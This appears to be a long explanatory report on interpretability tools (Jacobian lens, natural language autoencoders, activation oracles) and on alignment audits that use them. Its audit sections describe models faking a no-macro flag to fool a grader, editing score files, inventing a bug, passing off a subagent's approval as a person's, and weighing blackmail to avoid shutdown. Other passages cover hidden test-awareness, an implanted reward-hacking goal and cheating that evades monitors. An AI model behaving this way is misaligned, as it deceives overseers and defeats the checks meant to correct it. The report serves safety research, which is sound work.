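Before publishing, Anthropic sent a draft to several outside experts. Their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer.

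Nanda's team reproduced the finding that a model represents words in one language while working in another, and had moderate success getting the model to represent a concept internally on request. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

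On factual questions like the one about the spider, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the concept swap were just an indirect way of inserting the answer. Nanda attributes this to his questions being too easy and using closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He finds Anthropic's evidence on this point convincing. Still, his replication supports the lens as a way of reading a model more than it supports the causal claim that the spider example illustrates.

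Unlike Anthropic, the team also found that a Chinese phrase meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as a line of verse that looked like prose. The lens could show this phrase because Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. When the researchers suppressed this and similar phrases, the model was less likely to detect puns and rhymes. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that the single-token limit hides real content, and that the amount hidden depends on the model's vocabulary.

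The lens requires little data and compute. In Anthropic's tests, a lens built from ten text samples was almost as good as one built from 1,000, and Nanda's team used 25. Building a lens from four samples for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight H200 chips. Running it takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the usual final steps.

Nanda expects the lens to be most useful early in an investigation, for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour that nobody had thought of. He also expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular case. He would like to see data on how often it is misleading. Until then, a suspicious word in the lens is little more than a reason to look more closely.

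### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA describes an activation in ordinary prose, so it can express ideas and relationships that a list of single tokens cannot. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and in an NLA the compressed form is a written description. If a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

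Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described the method in May 2026. It uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. At one position in the prompt, the researchers insert the activation itself in place of a word. The verbalizer never sees the text that produced the activation.
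- The activation reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.

Training tries to make the guess as close as possible to the original. The reconstruction loss is

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where h is the original activation, z is the description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The double bars with the 2 mean squared distance, and E again means an average, this time over many activations and descriptions.

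The loss is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. If that error were 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

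Training from scratch did not work well, because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So the researchers trained both models on example descriptions first. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This initial training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

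During the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate Opus's guesses about another model's internal states. Opus wrote these descriptions from the text, without access to any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

Reinforcement learning then improves on the warm start. The reconstructor can learn from its errors by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer's output is a series of word choices, and the reconstruction error does not pass back through them in the usual way. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer instead writes several descriptions of each activation. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description, and the description's reward is the negative of the squared error. Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the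 verbalizer's earlier behaviour helps keep the text readable. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use the text, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The two models could in principle develop a private code that means something else to a human reader. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words. But they saw garbled text in some early runs without the warm start, even as the FVE rose, and they think enough further training would probably produce a code. The quality of the writing also fell steadily during training.

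The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to causes of behaviour. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme it with "rabbit", according to the NLA's description. They edited the description, replacing a rabbit, a habit and carrots with a mouse, a house and cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

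In another test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description and added the resulting difference to the activation, odd answers became much more common. The edit did not insert the answer, so this test is better evidence than the rhyme example that the model was using the idea in the description. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

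### The cost of an NLA

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would therefore take about 5 million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. AI agents' transcripts are often longer than 10,000 tokens, so an investigator has to choose which tokens to read and can miss reasoning that appears elsewhere.

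Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each NLA reads only one layer, and information readable at one layer may be missing from another. A developer could run a probe or the Jacobian lens on all of its traffic and use the NLA only on conversations that look suspicious, much as Google and Anthropic pass only a small share of traffic from their probes to a larger model.

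### Confabulation

The most obvious problem with NLA descriptions is confabulation. They contain false claims that read just like the true ones. In the poetry example, the description referred to an earlier line that did not exist, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet".

A reader can check a claim like this against the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and judge whether the text supported them. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Even the false claims were usually related to the text.

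When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared in several of the descriptions were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. In practice they read for themes and give more weight to what recurs. This is sensible, but repeated claims are not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer could make the same mistake about all of them.

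The reconstructor might also be used to check claims, since deleting a claim that reflects something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so more training of the same kind seems unlikely to lower it.

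All of these results concern claims about the text the model was reading. An overseer mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning, such as whether it suspects a test or intends to mislead a grader, and there is no text to check those claims against. The confabulation tests cannot show whether the verbalizer is more or less accurate about a model's reasoning than about its input, so the researchers look for separate evidence, such as an intervention or something in the training data, before they accept an explanation an NLA suggests.

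### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that takes a question as well as an activation, so an investigator can ask whether a model believes it is being tested instead of hoping the subject comes up in a general description. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, followed Karvonen's method. They built the oracle by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model under study. They ran the original model on some text, saved its activations at one layer, and inserted them at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, one per token, alongside a written question. They then trained the added weights so that the oracle answered correctly. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one run took about 18 hours on a single A100 chip.

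Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are hard to get because nobody knows in general what an activation contains. A common solution is to put the answer in the model's instructions. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user told the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The training question was how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer included paradoxes and quantum mechanics. The oracle learns to recover this answer from the model's activations. Whether it can then answer questions about a hidden goal that was not in the instructions depends on how well it generalises.

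Oracles are sensitive to how questions are worded. For the oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rephrasing raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests an answer, which the oracle may simply confirm. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, another oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

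An NLA isn't given a question that could suggest an answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to something that appears unprompted in its output than to an oracle's agreement with a suggestion.

 

### Whether the text adds anything to the input

A description can be accurate without giving an investigator any new information. If a model reads a suspicious email and the tool reports that the model is thinking about fraud, the tool may have picked up the email's contents and inferred the rest. *Privileged* information is information that a person can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the tools provide any.

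Li and colleagues tested two methods on models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, so it is an early kind of activation oracle. Earlier work had tested both on simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline had an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT and well above the 0.38 of Patchscopes. On a Ministral model, it scored 0.68, against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. A good score on these tests is therefore no evidence that a tool has read anything beyond the input.

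A separate model was trained to rebuild the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model given only the rebuilt text answered about as accurately as LIT did, so the activations evidently contain enough of the input for a tool to answer by reconstructing it. NLAs also sometimes quote their input word for word.

The third experiment separated information stored in the target model from information stored in the reading model. Li and colleagues made up people, along with fictional countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. Neither LIT nor Patchscopes, whose reading models had not been trained on the biographies, recovered any of the facts. When they trained the reading model on the same invented world, its accuracy rose to between 0.15 and 0.47, depending on the method and the type of fact.

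They then paired this better-informed reading model with a target that had never learned the facts. Accuracy was still between 0.12 and 0.50, so the reading model must have been using its own knowledge or guessing. Guessing explains some of the accuracy, because each type of fact had at most ten possible answers.

The experiment does not prove that the missing facts could be read from the target's activations. A simple probe trained on those activations did no better overall than LIT or Patchscopes, so the facts may have been hard to extract by any method. The models were also small, and Li and colleagues did not test NLAs.

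The criticism still applies to NLAs in principle. The verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation does not contain. They also say that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. Even the rhyme experiment leaves some doubt, because a reader could guess "rabbit" from a line about grabbing a carrot. The best evidence that NLAs go beyond the input comes from audits in which they indicated something the transcript gave little reason to suspect, and other records then confirmed it.

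The Jacobian lens is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use a second language model, which could supply its own knowledge. Its lists can still repeat words from the input. An auditor can use the text-only baseline as a control for any of these tools by asking a language model what it infers from the transcript alone, then checking what the readout adds.

### Blind spots in oracles

An oracle can learn to omit exactly what an investigator is looking for, and an omission, unlike a false claim, gives the investigator nothing to check. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) that it could hint at but not say. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. One would expect each oracle to become especially good at reading the copy it was trained on.

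Instead, among copies that gave hints freely and had trained only on the game, oracles did worse the more closely the model they were trained on matched the copy they were reading. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret word. Counting close associations as correct raised the figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

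The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The oracle still had the information but left it out of its answer, since a probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the secret word well above chance. Removing the oracle's additional weights from a group of middle layers partly restored the word, which suggests that training had changed how the oracle turned its internal representations into an answer.

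A likely explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore concepts present in every training example, because they don't help it tell one answer from another. If so, this could be a serious problem for audits, because a model with a persistent hidden goal might carry traces of it in nearly every activation. An auditor who trained an oracle on that model could then teach the oracle to overlook the goal.

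The same thing could happen with an NLA. Its reconstructor could learn to add any constant pattern by itself, so training would not push the verbalizer to mention it. But in one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from a model with an implanted goal, and its descriptions still mentioned the goal.

Bersia and Gaintseva studied one small model and five secret words, and a word in a guessing game is much simpler than a real hidden goal. Still, their most successful oracle was trained on an earlier version of the model, which suggests that auditors should do the same as a precaution. That version must predate the goal, but an auditor who is still looking for the goal may not know when the model acquired it.

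## What audits with these tools have found

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or habits its developer would reject, including ones that do not show in ordinary use. Readouts can contain false claims and leave things out, so auditors treat them as leads and look for other evidence before acting on them.

### From a readout to a finding

One of the most complete investigations concerned a language-switching fault rather than misaligned reasoning. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five of these conversations. In one, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered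 in Russian. Across the five conversations, the language that the model would switch to appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the switch, and other foreign languages almost never appeared, so the descriptions are unlikely to be random confabulation.

These readings suggested that the cause was training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. Such examples would teach the model to guess an English prompt's original language. The researchers later found training data that fitted this description, so the finding no longer depended on the NLA, and Anthropic had a specific fault to correct.

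An audit of misaligned reasoning follows the same steps. Someone notices odd behaviour, reads the activations, forms a hypothesis, tests it with a different method and then decides what to do. The test is usually the hard part, because training data doesn't record what a model intended.

### Cheating and fabricated results

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a training transcript in which the model was told to complete a task without macros (named shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code). The model used a macro anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. It wrote no explanation. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it.

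A reviewer could have spotted the false variable by reading the script, so the NLA adds only evidence of the model's motive. Its descriptions make it less likely that the model set the variable in good faith and then used a macro by mistake, but they don't rule that out. Anyone who saw the macro and the variable together would suspect a trick, and the verbalizer could have inferred one from traces of both in the activation. The experiment with rewarded even numbers showed that an NLA can pick up an unstated belief about grading, but in a different model and a much simpler setting.

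The Jacobian lens produced similar evidence in Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6. In one scenario described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens returned "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit. The researchers think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the fake numbers look plausible.

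In another scenario, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens returned "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In a third case, the model had a subagent (a second AI working under it) approve an action, then used the approval as if a person had given it. The lens returned "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message and "unsafe" as it acted.

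All three transcripts contain the misconduct, which makes the readings easy to believe but limits what they add. The timing in the kernel case is the most informative detail, because the model had not yet written anything deceptive for the lens to pick up. Gurnee and colleagues examined six scenarios with production models and reported an intervention in only one, the blackmail test. In the others, the word lists fit the behaviour, but nobody has shown that the concepts caused it.

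### Omissions that look like deception

Reading a model's internal states can also provide evidence against the most troubling explanation of its behavior. In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

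According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. Deception and incorrectness appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks an activation into many components, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. These features later outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output.

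The two methods agree on how the model arrived at 491. They provide less evidence about why it didn't mention the tool, which left the user with an incomplete report. A model that trusts its own arithmetic too much needs training to report disagreements with its tools, but a model that plans to mislead users is a far more serious problem for its developer.

In this kind of case, a list of words could also easily mislead an auditor. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a scenario in which Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong output. The lens returned "hiding" at the tool call and "secret" after the wrong result came back. Read alone, these words suggest a cover-up, but "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it cannot have been a reaction to the wrong number. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the instruction that tool calls were private.

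In an earlier audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, and the auditor gave it fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model left these allegations out of its answer and reported some research progress that it had made up. While the model read the results, the lens returned "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that the model omitted the allegations because it recognised them as planted text, rather than to protect Anthropic. It doesn't explain why the model made up research progress.

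### The blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's best-known safety tests, a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The test checks whether the model will use the affair to blackmail the executive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so under normal conditions.

The Jacobian lens showed what the model represented as it read the prompt, before it wrote anything. The lens returned "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also returned "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

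Researchers collected 28 words and word fragments that suggested an artificial situation, including "fictional", "benchmark", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the corresponding directions from Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout the prompt and response, and ran six versions of a blackmail scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or about 7%.

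Like the spider swap, this intervention is stronger evidence than a lens reading, and it shows that the model's good behaviour in the original test depended partly on its suspicion. The model still refused in the large majority of the altered runs, and its reasoning cited ethics rather than the artificial setting. The 7% is also not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use. The edit removed fragments such as "fals", which may have reduced the model's general ability to represent falsehood as well as its suspicion of a test.

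### How often models suspect a test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and generated an NLA description for each token. A language model grader then judged whether each description showed evaluation awareness, and they counted a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

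By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Stated suspicion exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates including 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name. The rate was below 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

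For comparison with real coding work, the researchers used 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The measure flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation that scored just above 5% might not differ from real use, though higher scores are better evidence of a difference.

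The model's beliefs can't be checked directly, so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should make the model more or less likely to suspect it was being tested. They derived one pattern by comparing the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which stated that the model was being tested. Adding this pattern raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

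They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, but several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results show that the measure tends to move in the right direction, but not that it is calibrated, so a rate of 26% may not mean that the model suspected a test 26% of the time. The rule of flagging a transcript when any one of 50 descriptions is judged positive is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. In a hypothetical case where each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a positive judgement, sampling 50 tokens would flag 22% of transcripts and sampling 100 would flag 39%, with no difference in the model. A description can also mention an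 evaluation without indicating how confident the model is that it is in one.

On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion, so it must have missed cases. The statement was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the statement showed no sign of suspicion. A low measured rate is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect a test. The measure is better suited to checking which of two versions of an evaluation the model finds more realistic.

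Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might prompt the model to work this out for the first time, and that a deceptive model might lie. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A model with a hidden goal

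The audits of production models cannot be used to measure a success rate, because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. Researchers can measure one by training a model to have a secret and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate such a model without knowing its objective, and three of the teams found it.

A later version of the game, from 2026, used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the audited model. Its makers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The alleged biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the audited model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its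 hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the audit to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier game. In different runs, the agent could talk to the audited model and use various combinations of an NLA, an SAE and a search tool for the training data. To win, the agent had to find out that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just list the habits.

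Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents with neither won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any combination. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, for instance, but none for the general idea of reward model bias.

The NLA could express that idea in a phrase. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found NLA descriptions that called it a known reward model bias. The NLA's training text included none of the documents about the Oxford paper, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, with the same knowledge. It mainly helped the agent connect the odd habits it had already found, and did not help it find many more.

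An NLA also raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the training data. But it gave no benefit when the agent could search only the text from pretraining, the early stage in which the model had read about the Oxford paper. The agent would search for "reward model" and find the documents almost immediately. Agents did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data, because they mostly searched the data from later stages when they had it. An ordinary text search can be more useful than reading activations when the training data contains the evidence and the auditor searches the right part of it.

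A success rate of 12% to 15% is an improvement on 3%, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. A developer could repeat the audit, and ten independent runs would have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success. But runs that use the same agent and the same NLA are likely to fail for the same reasons, and the developer would have to work out which of ten conflicting reports was correct.

The setup also helped the NLA. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules of the earlier game to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable, since the old rules undervalued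 that evidence, but it favours tools that supply it.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same implanted objective. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three types of prompt they tried, one of which included neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared when they tested a model without the hidden goal or used the older logit lens. The result is clear, but the researchers already knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know this would see them in a list dominated by "assistant", "bot", "chat" and similar words, and might not think they mattered.

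### A model trained to cheat at coding

Another test used a model that Anthropic researchers had led into sabotage less directly. They trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding exercises. The model learned to cheat on many of the exercises and also misbehaved in other ways nobody had taught it. Safety training then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

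Gurnee and colleagues compared a clean version of the model with versions taken after each of these three stages. They gave all four the same 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten words at the start of the response. One request was for a program that checks whether a credit card number is valid. When the researchers made the response begin with "I", the lens returned "code", "request" and "prompt" for the clean model, but it returned many words like "fraud" and "deliberately" for the three altered versions.

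The same difference appeared across all 40 requests. It was smaller but still present after the safety training, so the lens detected something the chat tests had missed. The difference did not appear in any version on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would not have found it.

It is less clear that the words reflected an intention to deceive. They already appeared strongly after training on the synthetic documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for any cheating. The researchers interpret the signal as a disposition to cheat, which the documents may have given the model. But the documents may also have created a strong association between coding and fraud, and the lens could return the same words for either. The signal grew during the coding stage and shrank after safety training, which fits a disposition better than a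 fixed association but does not rule out the association.

### What implanted misalignment can show

When researchers deliberately misalign a model, they know what an audit should find, so they can show that a tool works at least sometimes and that one tool works better than another. In the SAE result, for example, without a known hidden goal to check against, an auditor might have mistaken a feature for chocolate in recipes for progress.

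These audits do not show how often models become misaligned by accident, or how easy natural misalignment would be to find. The Haiku model was trained on text that named its goal, described it explicitly, and cited a supposed university as the source. Tools that output words are well suited to finding a concept the model learned from text. A goal that emerged gradually from millions of rewards might have no short description and might influence the model only in certain situations. Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

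Other auditing experiments have found that models trained on synthetic documents are easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the bad behaviour, and that further training to resist auditors makes auditing harder still. In those experiments, the auditing agent did best with tools that did not read the model's internal states. The coding model is somewhat closer to natural misalignment, since much of its bad behaviour was a side effect of training, but its developers still began by training it on documents about cheating.

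Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian lens could miss misbehaviour that has become routine for a model. Implanted goals are also usually recent additions, so they may not be a good test of this.

### Nanda's case for several layers

Neel Nanda, whose team later replicated some of the Jacobian lens results, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He was rejecting a view he once held, that reading a system's internals is the only way to be confident it is safe, because a deceptive system can easily fake its answers but not its internal computation. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable, but he thinks interpretability has problems that are just as hard to solve.

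The tools are inaccurate and miss things, partly because a model can spread a concept across many numbers that also encode other concepts. Researchers also can't check the tools' readings against a known record of what a real model is thinking, so they find it hard to tell whether the tools are improving. Much of what a model does may consist of special cases that no simple explanation covers. A capable enough system might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools could not read it.

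Nanda's most important objection is that an auditor who finds no deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether one would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be sure. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is not. He has a very high standard in mind, perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe from a system much more intelligent than people. He does not expect any current method to meet it, but he allows that a breakthrough, perhaps by large numbers of AI researchers, could prove him wrong.

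Nanda wrote this before NLAs and the Jacobian lens existed. These tools make it easier to come up with explanations, but the hidden-goal audit supports his main point. An auditor who ran that investigation only once, even with an NLA, would most likely have missed a goal that the model did have.

He still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several, because even an inaccurate tool helps if it catches some of what the other layers miss. They could use probes, which take little compute, to select conversations for closer review. Tools that take more compute could help them investigate strange behaviour by producing explanations to test by other means, as the NLA did with the wrong tool result. Researchers could also suppress a model's internal representation of being tested to make a test more informative, as they later did with Sonnet 4.5.

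Anthropic's recent practice broadly resembles this. After using NLAs to audit Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, it planned to add NLA checks for unverbalized evaluation awareness to its future audits. It still relies heavily on evidence from behaviour in its decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the disclosure of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

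For the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of that drop may come from the model recognising a test, and rerunning the scenarios with its suspicion suppressed, as in the blackmail experiment, would help show how much.

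## Training a model on what the tools reveal

If a readout shows a model planning to cheat, the developer can stop the action, reject or restart the training run that produced the model, or train on the readout by rewarding and penalising the model according to what it shows. This training might remove the misaligned reasoning, but it might instead remove only the signs that the tool detects, leaving the model misaligned and the tool unable to detect the problem.

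### Stopping, restarting and penalising

A monitor can raise an alarm in time for people to stop an action, as OpenAI's did in the replay of the Hugging Face attack. Stopping an action doesn't change the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the monitor unless the developer later trains it on transcripts of the stopped actions.

A developer can also test a model during or after training, and discard it or go back to an earlier version if it fails. This is expensive for large models, though developers sometimes accept delays. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes may end up with one that passes for the wrong reason, but each run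 produces only one pass-or-fail result, which limits this risk.

Rewards and penalties give the model far more feedback. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model on 256 outputs at each of 400 steps, so a monitor could affect the reward for 102,400 outputs in a single run.

If a monitor penalises cheating, a model can avoid the penalty by attempting the task honestly or by cheating undetected, and reinforcement learning can make either more common. In a coding task used by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B earned 3 points if its program passed the tests and half a point if the code compiled, but a flaw in the task let it pass without solving the problem. The researchers simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and deducted 3 points for each output it flagged. Cheating then earned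 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned about 1.25.

Honest work earned more on average, but an undetected cheat still earned the full 3.5 points. The simulated monitor made its mistakes at random, so the model couldn't learn which cheats it would miss. A real monitor's mistakes usually have a pattern, and a model that finds it by chance gets a large reward. On these figures, cheating would earn more on average than honest work if the monitor caught fewer than 75% of cheats.

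### OpenAI's experience with the chain of thought

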